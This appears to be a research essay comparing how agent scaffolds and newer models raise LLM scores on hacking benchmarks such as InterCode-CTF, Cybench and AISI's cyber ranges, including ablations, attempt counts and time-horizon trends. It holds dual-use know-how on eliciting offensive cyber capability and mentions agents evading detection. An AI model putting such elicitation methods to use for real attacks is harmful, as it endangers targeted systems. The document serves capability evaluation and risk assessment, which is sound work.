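| No added software packages | 78 (92%) | 3 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 (92%) | 3 |
| Plan from GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 (93%) | 2 |

The last row is the most relevant to what one model can do, because GPT-4o was the only model used. It wrote the plan as well as the thoughts and commands, and the agent still solved 79 tasks, up from 26 with GPT-4o in the bare scaffold. The increase to five attempts doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-4o solved only 43 tasks in the bare scaffold even with ten attempts.

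The losses in the six table rows that change something other than the main model add up to 23 tasks, less than half of the 55-task gain. The total falls short partly because no row removes ReAct's thoughts or cuts the memory back to five short outputs, and these may have been the two most valuable changes.

The parts also overlap. Suppose an agent could solve a challenge with either a decoding tool or a short Python script. Removing the tool has no effect as long as the agent can still run scripts reliably, and vice versa. The bare agent had neither the tool nor a reliable way to run scripts, so it failed. An ablation that removes one part at a time would score both changes at zero for this challenge, even though removing both makes the agent fail.

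Allowing five attempts hides losses in a similar way. Suppose the agent solves a task in 80% of attempts, and removing part of the scaffold lowers this to 60%. A single-attempt score would drop 20 points on such tasks. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from $1 - 0.2^5$, or 99.97%, to $1 - 0.4^5$, or 98.98%, a drop of about one point. Losing structured output may have lowered the score more than the other scaffold changes did because retrying doesn't help much with it. A model that tends to write commands the scaffold can't parse will tend to do so in every attempt.

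A later experiment with a single attempt per task fits this explanation. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* reports that CTFAgent, which adds two large modules to a basic agent, solved 73 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, against 39 for the original InterCode set-up. Removing one module reduced the number of tasks solved by 14, and removing the other reduced it by 12. These losses add up to 26 of the 34 tasks gained, a much larger share than in the Palisade experiment. But each module combines more features than Palisade's individual changes, so the number of attempts is probably not the only reason for the difference.

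The order of the smaller rows means little, because Turtayev and colleagues report one score per configuration, without error bars, and a difference of one or two tasks could easily be luck. Their figures for the gain from planning vary by about that much. They write that the hybrid agent solved four more tasks than ReAct, but their chart shows five more with five attempts each, and the ablation shows three.

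The ten-turn row may also combine two changes, a shorter turn limit and the loss of the planning step. That step comes just before turn 12, so an agent with only ten turns would never reach it unless the team moved it, which they don't mention. If they didn't move it, the row describes plain ReAct with a short limit. Its 77 solved tasks are close to the 76 that ReAct solved with five attempts in the main results.

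Switching to GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, caused the largest loss in the table, with ten fewer tasks solved in the same scaffold. So even in an experiment famous for its scaffolding gains, changing the model made more difference than removing any one scaffold part the team tested.

### Objections to the result

GPT-4o did not need the extra attempts or the o1-preview planner for 45 of the 55 tasks gained, since it solved 71 tasks with one attempt and no help from another model. The other ten came from some mixture of more attempts, more turns and better plans.

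Tuning to the benchmark is harder to rule out. Turtayev and colleagues read logs from the 85 tasks, changed the scaffold in response and then scored it on the same 85. They installed tools that the agent had tried to use on these tasks, and they chose when the agent should plan by checking what raised the score. An agent built this way will usually do somewhat worse on new challenges of the same kind. The standard safeguard is to set some tasks aside, tune on the rest and report the score on the tasks set aside, but they report no such split.

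The most specific tuning seems to have mattered little, since the agent solved only three fewer tasks without the added packages. ReAct, a longer memory and structured output are general techniques unrelated to picoCTF. The gain of 45 tasks therefore seems unlikely to be mostly overfitting, though the final 95% may well overestimate performance on new high-school challenges by a few points.

CTFAgent offers a rough check because its developers also entered it in picoCTF 2024, a live competition with 46 challenges. It solved 19, which put it in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams. The scaffold from the NYU CTF benchmark solved 12, which put it in the top 47.2%. The better scaffold still helped on new tasks. But CTFAgent's 41% solve rate was far below its 73% on InterCode-CTF. The new challenges may have been harder, so the difference can't be used to measure overfitting.

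The team also suspected that some of the challenges were in the models' training data, which could have inflated scores, but their test for this was inconclusive. Familiarity with the challenges wouldn't by itself explain why the same model did so much better in the new scaffold. It might still have contributed if the new scaffold made it easier for GPT-4o to use memorized information.

### Which older models?

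Palisade Research concludes in its summary of the work that InterCode-CTF had seemed hard for language models only because earlier testers lacked effective elicitation strategies. The experiment supports this broad conclusion for GPT-4o. A tester who used only the bare scaffold would have reported 31% for a model that could reach 84% in one attempt.

However, the low scores Palisade set out to explain came from GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra 1.0. The team ran GPT-4 only in the bare scaffold, where it solved 53 tasks with ten attempts, and did not run Gemini at all. They gave o1-preview a single attempt in the bare scaffold and then used it only as a planner, so the best score it could reach on its own is also unknown.

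"Older models" can therefore mean the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was four months old when the paper appeared. It can also mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, using plans from o1-preview. The team published no bare-scaffold score for GPT-4o mini, so its gain is unknown. The experiment does not show that a model from 2023 could have scored 95%, or even 80%.

Models no newer than August 2024 were enough to reach 93% on the 85 tasks, so the similar percentages that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 achieved on a different task list in 2026 are not in themselves evidence of new ability. The experiment does not settle whether the earlier gains, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4o in 2024, came from a better model or a better scaffold. GPT-4 beat GPT-4o in the bare scaffold, which might mean that GPT-4 had at least as much hidden skill, but it might equally mean that GPT-4 was better suited to that scaffold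 and had less to gain from a new one.

Running GPT-4 in the final scaffold might not have been a fair test anyway. The June 2023 version had a context window of 8,192 tokens, or very roughly 33,000 characters of English text, while thirty command outputs at the 3,500-character cap total 105,000 characters. On long tasks the scaffold would have had to cut the history again, so GPT-4 would have lost one of the improvements that GPT-4o had. Turtayev and colleagues also describe structured output as a GPT-4o feature, and GPT-4o solved eight fewer tasks without it.

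The paper concludes that little engineering may be enough to unlock such capabilities, while Palisade says in its summary that eliciting them took significant effort. Both can be true, since each technique was simple and public but finding a combination that worked took weeks. The simplicity probably matters more for risk assessment, because an attacker can now copy the finished design.

### Later tests

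There appears to be no published rerun of GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 or o1-preview in Palisade's final scaffold. The closest substitute is the CTFAgent result for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, which solved 73 of 100 tasks with one attempt and up to 30 rounds per task. This suggests that the GPT-4 family could do considerably better than the 40% from 2023.

Two features of that test weaken the comparison. One of CTFAgent's modules looks up relevant techniques in a database built from competitors' published solutions, so it gives the model new knowledge as well as drawing out what it already has. Without that module, GPT-4 Turbo solved 59 tasks. The researchers also don't name the model where they report the 39-task baseline, although they say they mainly used GPT-4 in their evaluations. If the baseline model was GPT-4 Turbo, better tools and prompts alone added about 20 tasks, less than half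 of what GPT-4o gained from Palisade's changes.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, later tested different models in a single scaffold, an improved version of EnIGMA, with one attempt and 40 turns per task on 91 of the InterCode-CTF tasks. Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 65.9% before any extra training for hacking. Their main experiments test a way of training such models and do not address the gaps in Palisade's experiment.

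Peters (2025), a software engineer who paid for the work himself, came closer in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. He ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and several later models on InterCode-CTF in the same ReAct agent, with one attempt and 15 tool calls per task. He pooled the results with those from four other benchmarks to estimate how long a task each model could handle, but his write-up gives no separate InterCode-CTF scores. He had wanted to include GPT-4 and early Gemini and Claude models, but believed their developers had withdrawn them.

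That may have been premature for GPT-4. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled the June 2023 version for shutdown on 23 October 2026, more than a year after Peters published. It gave 28 July 2025 as the shutdown date for o1-preview. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but an outside researcher can no longer count on running either model.

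The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that Palisade used are available until 14 January 2027. Until then, anyone can run the bare GPT-4o mini baseline that is missing from the experiment, or tune a scaffold for GPT-4o on half of the 85 tasks and score it on the other half.

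## Other tests that kept the model fixed

The 53-point gain in the Palisade experiment could be unusual, because the experiment used high-school challenges and its engineers tuned the scaffold on the tasks they scored it on. Other researchers have changed the set-up around a fixed model, using other tasks and models from several developers. One found an even larger gain, but most found much smaller effects, and in several cases the more elaborate set-up lowered the score.

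### Project Naptime

In April 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that includes small C++ programs with memory bugs. The model received a program's source code and had to reply once, with an input that would trigger the bug. It could not write out any reasoning or run the program first. Every model did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking.

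That June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran the same tests with a scaffold called Naptime. It gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps per attempt, and it encouraged the model to reason at length. A separate program checked whether each attempt succeeded. The tests have no flags, but they resemble CTF challenges because every program contains a bug and a computer can verify the solution.

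Glazunov and Brand reported a rise from 5% to 100% on the buffer overflow tests, where an input too long for its allotted space overwrites neighbouring memory. They also reported a rise from 24% to 76% on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. Both comparisons are between a single attempt in Meta's set-up and ten or twenty attempts in Naptime. The second comparison probably also changes the model, since the 76% is GPT-4 Turbo's score, and that model scored 16% in Meta's paper rather than 24%.

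Their full results allow a fairer comparison because they include reruns of Meta's one-reply prompt with one, ten and twenty attempts. The memory corruption rows below use a corrected version of the tests. In the original version, many programs crashed on any character that wasn't a letter or digit, which gave models an easy way to pass.

| Test | Model | One reply, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | One reply, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
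|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Buffer overflow | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

On the buffer overflow tests, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 69 points even when Naptime and the one-reply prompt each got one attempt. That is more than Palisade's changes added for GPT-4o. The one-reply prompt never produced a complete solution. With twenty attempts it scored only 0.20, all of it partial credit for inputs of roughly the right length.

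The memory corruption result mostly doesn't hold up. GPT-4 Turbo's one-reply score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when Glazunov and Brand rebuilt the original test programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. The rebuild made crashes easier to detect but didn't change the agent. On the rebuilt tests, Naptime added only 6 points to GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score. It lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's single-attempt score by 5 points but raised its twenty-attempt score by 26, so whether the scaffold seems to help that model depends on how many attempts are counted.

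GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on either measure in the buffer overflow tests. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit, because it has to request the code, write a valid script, run the program and report the result without a mistake. The prompt was also partly responsible, because it did not say that the model had to exploit a vulnerability, and smaller models often failed to work this out. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the twenty-attempt score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. It might also have helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Glazunov and Brand report no such run.

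### Interactive tools and Cybench's four scaffolds

A simple scaffold runs one command, waits for it to finish and returns the output. This doesn't work well for a debugger, which pauses a program partway through and waits for further instructions, or for a server that requires a series of responses. Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues designed the agent in *EnIGMA* (2025) to keep a debugger or server connection open while it issues other commands. They tested it on 390 challenges from four benchmarks, and it set records on NYU CTF Bench, InterCode-CTF and Cybench. They report that the new tools and interfaces substantially improved performance.

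EnIGMA's records don't measure how much its interactive tools contributed, since it also differed from earlier record holders in other ways. Palisade's agent later beat EnIGMA on InterCode-CTF without interactive tools, though with more attempts. Those challenges are easy enough that a short script can often replace a debugging session, so the tools may matter more on harder ones.

*EnIGMA* also describes a failure called soliloquizing, in which the model makes up the output of a command instead of waiting for the scaffold to run it. An agent that does this may abandon a correct approach because of a made-up result, so a low score could reflect how the model and scaffold exchange messages as well as how well the model hacks.

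Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea on Cybench in 2024. In their standard scaffold, "structured bash", the model writes a reflection, a plan, a thought and a log entry with each command. They compared it with a version in which the model writes only the command, one with a fuller terminal (the "pseudoterminal") and one with web search. Each agent had three attempts per challenge and the same turn and token limits.

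| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved (of 40) | GPT-4o, solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 7 (17.5%) | 7 (17.5%) |
| Command only | 6 (15%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Pseudoterminal | 8 (20%) | 4 (10%) |
| Web search | 8 (20%) | 6 (15%) |

The pseudoterminal and web search each helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effects of scaffolding depend on the model. They suggest that both additions give an agent more options but also complicate its task, and that only some models benefit overall.

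The solve counts are weak evidence for this. Each challenge is worth 2.5 points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement was one challenge and GPT-4o's largest drop was three. Even if those three were the only outcomes that changed, chance alone would move them all in the same direction a quarter of the time.

Cybench's guided mode, which adds intermediate questions, gives somewhat better evidence. In that mode, the pseudoterminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's flag count from 7 to 11 but lowered GPT-4o's from 9 to 8. GPT-4o's share of correct intermediate answers also fell, from 40.1% to 27.1%, so the pseudoterminal probably did hurt GPT-4o. The benefit to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain, because its share of correct intermediate answers fell from 51.1% to 49.1%.

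Cybench's difficulty limited how much any scaffold could help. Without guidance, neither model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes in any of the four scaffolds. Having the models write out their reasoning instead of giving only commands let Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve one more challenge and GPT-4o two more, far fewer than the 45 tasks GPT-4o gained in Palisade's experiment. Palisade changed more than the reasoning step, but its experiment also included many tasks that GPT-4o could solve with a better set-up, while Cybench had few in 2024.

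### A fixed computing budget

Wei and colleagues asked how far someone could improve an agent with a small, fixed amount of computing and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with downloadable weights, in the scaffold from NYU CTF Bench. They split their 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing, a safeguard that Palisade's experiment lacked. The unimproved agent solved an average of 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 turns. By default, they ran each task 12 times, so this baseline is more stable than most in the literature.

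They then measured five ways to improve the agent: more attempts, more turns, revising the prompt after each failure, redesigning the agent's workflow, and training the model on its own successful runs. With a budget of eight hours on one H100 data-centre graphics processor, the best result beat the baseline by more than 40% in relative terms, raising the score from 58% to at least 81%, or from about 21 tasks to 29. The computing cost less than $36.

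However, the baseline had one attempt, while the best method, prompt revision, could use up to 15 within the budget, so the gain combines extra attempts with better prompts. Wei and colleagues also compared prompt revision with plain repetition for the same number of attempts, and revision scored higher. Some of the gain must therefore come from what the agent learned from its failures, but most of it could still come from the extra attempts.

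Raising the turn limit improved single-attempt scores up to 40 turns but not beyond. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, which extra turns can't fix. In the workflow test, the model proposed changes to the scaffold and recorded how each version scored on the development tasks. Some versions beat the original with one attempt, but scores varied widely between versions.

Self-training changes the model's weights, so the study's self-training result should be left out of estimates of what a fixed model can do. Five rounds of training on just 33 successful runs raised the score on the test tasks, whatever the number of attempts. The result still matters for risk assessment, because an attacker who has downloaded a model can retrain it as easily as change its scaffold.

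### One model in five scaffolds

In May 2026 the security company Alias Robotics published the most direct comparison of complete scaffolds on Cybench. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* reports results for one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on the same 33 challenges with the same time limits. Claude Code and Codex CLI are programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, adapted here to run alias2-mini. Mistral Vibe is a smaller programming agent from the French company Mistral AI, and GCAI and CAI are Alias Robotics' own security agents.

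| Scaffold | Solved (of 33) | Input tokens, all challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 (45%) | 1,010 million |
| Codex CLI | 15 (45%) | 339 million |
| GCAI | 10 (30%) | 294 million |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 (30%) | 193 million |
| CAI | 7 (21%) | 159 million |

The gap between the best scaffold, Claude Code, and the worst, CAI, is probably not due to luck. Claude Code solved nine challenges that CAI failed, and CAI solved one that Claude Code failed. Two equally good scaffolds would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifty, but the chance is higher when the two are picked as the best and worst of five.

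CAI's smaller budget may explain part of the gap. CAI stops after $10 of model use or 100 turns, and the scaffolds that solved more challenges also read more tokens. The relationship is loose, since Claude Code read three times as many tokens as Codex CLI and solved no more challenges. Still, the comparison can't separate the effect of CAI's design from that of its lower spending limit.

Alias Robotics sells alias2-mini and has an interest in the outcome. Its scaffold, CAI, came last, so the company did not simply favour its own product. But its main claim is that a combination of several scaffolds works best, and the system that combines them is also its own.

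Different scaffolds solved different challenges, which is the evidence for this claim. Between them, Claude Code, Codex CLI, GCAI and CAI solved 17 challenges, two more than the best of them alone. Mistral Vibe solved one that none of those four had. When the first four ran side by side and could share findings through a common file, they solved 19.

Repeated runs of a single scaffold might have done as well as the union. Each scaffold had only one run at each challenge, so the union is also the best of four attempts. Suppose a scaffold always solves 14 of the challenges and solves another four in a quarter of its runs. It would average 15 solves in one run, like Claude Code and Codex CLI, but over four runs it would solve an average of

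$$14 + 4 \times (1 - 0.75^4) \approx 16.7$$

challenges at least once. A few unreliable solves are therefore enough to match the union without any difference between scaffolds.

In a separate test with different limits, alias2-mini solved 16 of the same 33 challenges with three attempts, one fewer than the four scaffolds solved between them. When Alias Robotics reran the four scaffolds in parallel without communication, they again solved 17, but one of the challenges was different. The researchers acknowledge that rerunning a scaffold might recover some of the challenges it missed, but they didn't run any scaffold four times under the same conditions to find out.

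The further rise from 17 to 19 is also weak evidence that sharing findings helps. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* names five challenges that the group solved only when it could share findings, and credits three of them to CAI. But CAI never read or wrote anything in the shared file, so it can't have benefited from the other agents' findings. It presumably solved those three because it had another chance at them.

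The solve counts are somewhat uncertain because one table in the paper contradicts the challenge-by-challenge list behind the figures above. The table gives 17 to 20 solves for each of the four scaffolds and 29 for their union. The researchers label the list as coming from runs after a fix to their anti-cheating measures, so the table's higher counts may date from before the fix.

### Agent architectures and sampling settings

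Some scaffolds divide the work among several copies of a model. In April 2026, David and Gervais compared four such designs with a single agent in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, holding the prompts, tools and budget per run constant. They built 20 small programs and web services with one planted vulnerability each. An agent succeeded if it named the right type of vulnerability and a checking program confirmed that its attack worked. They ran all five set-ups with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, both with and without access to the source code, making 600 runs in total.

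A single agent succeeded in 50.8% of runs. A central planner that passed its best idea to a specialist succeeded in 36.7%. Three agents that voted on what to try reached 45.8%, and a mixed design reached 51.7%. The highest success rate, 64.2%, came from three copies of the single agent that worked independently, with the scaffold keeping the strongest result.

Much of this ranking seems to follow from how many ideas each design could test. The central planner tested only its first choice, the voting and mixed designs tested up to two, and the single agent worked through its list until something succeeded. The three independent copies each had their own list, which amounts to three attempts. They scored 20 points higher than the single agent without source code (95% interval 8 to 33) and 7 points higher with it (0 to 15), at about two and a half times the cost per success.

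The scaffold's design changed the success rate by up to 27.5 percentage points, while the choice of model changed it by 4.5. But the three models were of similar strength, so this doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models over a period as long as 2023 to 2026. Source access changed the rate by 34 points and the type of target changed it by 49, which suggests that the choice of tasks can matter more than the scaffold or the model.

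Settings that control how a model generates text can also change its score. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) kept the D-CIPHER agent scaffold fixed and varied only these settings, using 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench with one attempt each. One setting, top-p, restricts the model to its most likely next words. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 challenges with no restriction and 32 to 34 under most of the restricted values. GPT-4.1 solved 20 challenges with a 4,096-token output limit but only 10 with a limit of 8,192.

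GPT-4.1's drop is slightly more than two standard errors if the two scores are independent, so it may be real, though it is odd for a model to do worse with more room to write. Claude 4 Sonnet's gain of about five challenges is only about one standard error. Shao and colleagues report that its score also peaked at the highest temperature, which makes the output more random, and at the middle token limit. However, all three peaks are the same 38 solves in the default configuration, so they may all come from a single run that went well.

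### Effect sizes compared

The table lists the main changes alongside Palisade's. "Runs" is the number of times the researchers repeated the measurement, and a dash means they don't report it. Scores can't be compared across rows, but the size of the change within each row can.

| Test | Model | Change | Tasks | Attempts | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, InterCode-CTF | GPT-4o | Bare agent to ReAct | 85 | 1 | 1 | 31% to 84% |
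| Glazunov and Brand, buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | One reply to Naptime | – | 1 | – | 2% to 71% |
| Glazunov and Brand, memory corruption, corrected | GPT-4 Turbo | One reply to Naptime | – | 1 | – | 26% to 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Cybench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Structured bash to pseudoterminal | 40 | Best of 3 | 1 | 17.5% to 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Cybench | GPT-4o | Structured bash to pseudoterminal | 40 | Best of 3 | 1 | 17.5% to 10% |
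| Wei and colleagues, InterCode-CTF | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | Baseline to best method within budget | 36 | 1, then up to 15 | 12 for the baseline | 58% to at least 81% |
| *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Cybench | alias2-mini | CAI to Claude Code | 33 | 1 | 1 | 21% to 45% |
| David and Gervais, own targets | Average of three models | Single agent to central planner | 20, with and without source code | 1 | 1 | 51% to 37% |
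| David and Gervais, own targets | Average of three models | Single agent to three independent copies | 20, with and without source code | 1, then 3 | 1 | 51% to 64% |
| Shao and colleagues, NYU CTF Bench subset | Claude 4 Sonnet | Restricted to unrestricted top-p | 50 | 1 | – | 64–68% to 76% |
| Shao and colleagues, NYU CTF Bench subset | GPT-4.1 | Token limit from 4,096 to 8,192 | 50 | 1 | – | 40% to 20% |

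Palisade's finding generalises in that changing only the set-up can turn a very low score into a high one. But both gains of more than 50 points started from a set-up that lacked something basic. Meta's prompt allowed no reasoning and no second try, and Palisade's bare agent could see only fragments of its last five outputs. In the other rows with equal attempts, the agent usually had the basics already, and the score changed by at most 24 points in either direction.

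The starting point of a CTF trend therefore matters most, because a score from 2023 or 2024 might be far too low if the tester used a bare set-up. Switching between two reasonably complete scaffolds could easily explain a gap of 10 or 20 points between neighbouring results, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 20% to nearly 100%.

### Minimal scaffolds

If the basics account for most of the gain, a short program that supplies them should perform nearly as well as an elaborate one. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) offers some support for this from penetration testing, in which an agent attacks a whole network instead of a single puzzle. Its scaffold has 630 lines of Python, while the core code of three comparable agents ranges from about 1,800 to 9,100 lines. Its planner keeps a list of tasks and hands them one at a time to an executor, which runs commands and reports back.

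The test used a practice network of Windows servers divided into three domains, which are groups of computers and accounts managed together. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each took over at least one domain in every run and all three in three of five runs. With only five runs per model, each model's true rate of taking over all three domains could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Mini-SWE-agent, an even simpler scaffold for programming tasks, broke into the same network in pilot runs but did not get as far as a multi-stage attack. Happe and Cito note that it has no way to manage a long series of actions, and they treat the result as an observation about one model in one scaffold. They expect models to need less scaffolding as they improve, but they also cite work in which smaller models still gained from more structured scaffolds.

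The Alias Robotics results fit this picture for alias2-mini, a model of middling strength. With that model, the GCAI scaffold solved 10 of the 33 Cybench challenges and Claude Code solved 15. GCAI has 1,344 lines of code, while the other main scaffolds have at least 293,000, yet it beat one of them, CAI. Code size is a poor guide to performance, but alias2-mini did gain something from the best of the elaborate scaffolds.

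None of these studies tested a frontier model in both a minimal and an elaborate scaffold on the same CTF challenges. Happe and Cito's results show that a small scaffold can be enough for a strong attack, but not how much a larger one would add, because they did not test the larger agents on their network. The network may also be too easy to show the difference, since they say it leaves little room to measure further progress.

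## Keeping the scaffold fixed to track models over time

The experiments so far kept the model fixed and changed the software around it. A forecaster needs the reverse experiment, in which successive models run with the same scaffold, budget, tasks and scoring rule. If scores still rise, better scaffolding can't be the reason.

Even with the scaffold fixed, scores can rise for more than one reason. A newer model may know more about hacking, or it may just work better in that scaffold, for example by writing commands in the right format or keeping track of a long history. Both are changes in the model, so both belong in a model trend, but a better fit with one scaffold may not help in another.

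### AISI's time horizons

AISI published the best-documented series of this kind in May 2026. AISI runs each model on its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks that test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. Every model gets a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI reports the results as time horizons instead of percentages. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI measured directly for over a third of its tasks and took from expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, so it should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite.

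The method comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, on the assumption that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human completion time, $h_{50}$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off. Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

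$$h_{80} = \frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so a chart should never mix the two thresholds.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/D}$ in a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
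|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI, February 2026, leaving out any one model | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 5.3 to 7.6 times |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

AISI describes the change from 8 months to 4.7 months as an acceleration, but the two estimates cover different periods. The 8-month trend in AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* starts in early 2023. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some of the difference may therefore come from leaving out the slower early years, though that would still mean progress was faster after 2024 than before.

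The leave-one-out range of 4.1 to 5.0 months shows that no single model drives the February estimate, but it doesn't test how much the estimate depends on the choice of tasks or their estimated lengths. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. If experts overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same, but if they overestimated long tasks more than short ones, the horizon would appear to grow faster than it did.

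Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite has no tasks long enough to show clearly where these models' success rate falls to 80%. Their time horizons are extrapolations with very large upper error bars, and AISI can't tell whether the two models mark a new, faster trend.

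AISI accepts that the token cap and simple scaffold understate what models can do, as GPT-5.5's sixth task shows, because they make time horizons measurable and comparable. Because of the cap, the trend also partly measures token efficiency: a model that learns to solve the same task with half as many tokens may get a longer time horizon.

Even so, AISI's series is strong evidence of model improvement since late 2024. A roughly sixfold yearly increase in task length can't come from better scaffolding if the scaffold stays the same. The series is weaker evidence about 2023 and 2024, when InterCode-CTF scores rose most.

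### The Zero Energy comparison

A more recent AISI result looks like an even clearer model effect. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, covers three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, or "cyber ranges". AISI planted a weak route for attackers in an earlier range, The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

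| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to be luck. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, two equally capable models would produce a split this uneven in this direction about one time in 364.

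A difference in set-up could explain the gap, though. For example, half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took more than 42 hours, so a one-day limit would have turned many of them into failures. The result is only provisional evidence of a jump between models until someone confirms that all three had the same scaffold, token limit and time limit. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a detailed news account, gives none of these. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is the place to check.

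Some test conditions seem to have been the same for all three models. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for each, so a difference in safeguards doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. Thesis9 reports that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. If the error affected every run, it made the range easier without favouring any model. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its zero result doesn't set a firm limit on what it can do.

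Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra also mixes a change of generation with a change of product tier, because Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are a better-matched pair. Both succeeded in every completed run, but the newer model's median time and cost were each more than 60% lower. Time and cost can therefore be used to track progress after success rates reach 100%, although they also depend on the developer's server speed and prices.

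On single tasks, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was much smaller. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 94% for Sol and 100% for Astra in simulated network attacks, 85% and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 51% and 52% in evading detection. These figures are compatible with AISI's, because an attack on a whole network requires a long chain of steps to succeed. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 85% of the time completes the chain in $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%, of its runs. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this calculation is only illustrative, but a jump from no solves to all solves need not mean an equally large jump in skill.

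### Where a reference scaffold misleads

A scaffold can suit one family of models better than another. In Palisade's bare agent, both o1-preview and the much older GPT-4 beat GPT-4o. AISI fits its trend to the best models at each date, whoever made them. If its scaffold suited one developer's models better, the trend would mostly follow that developer's releases.

Reference scaffolds also become outdated. One written in 2023 might cut the history to fit the short context windows of that year's models, or expect commands as free text when newer models work better with structured tool calls. Newer models would then face restrictions that no current user would put on them, and the trend would understate their improvement. But if the scaffold is updated, new scores are no longer directly comparable with earlier ones.

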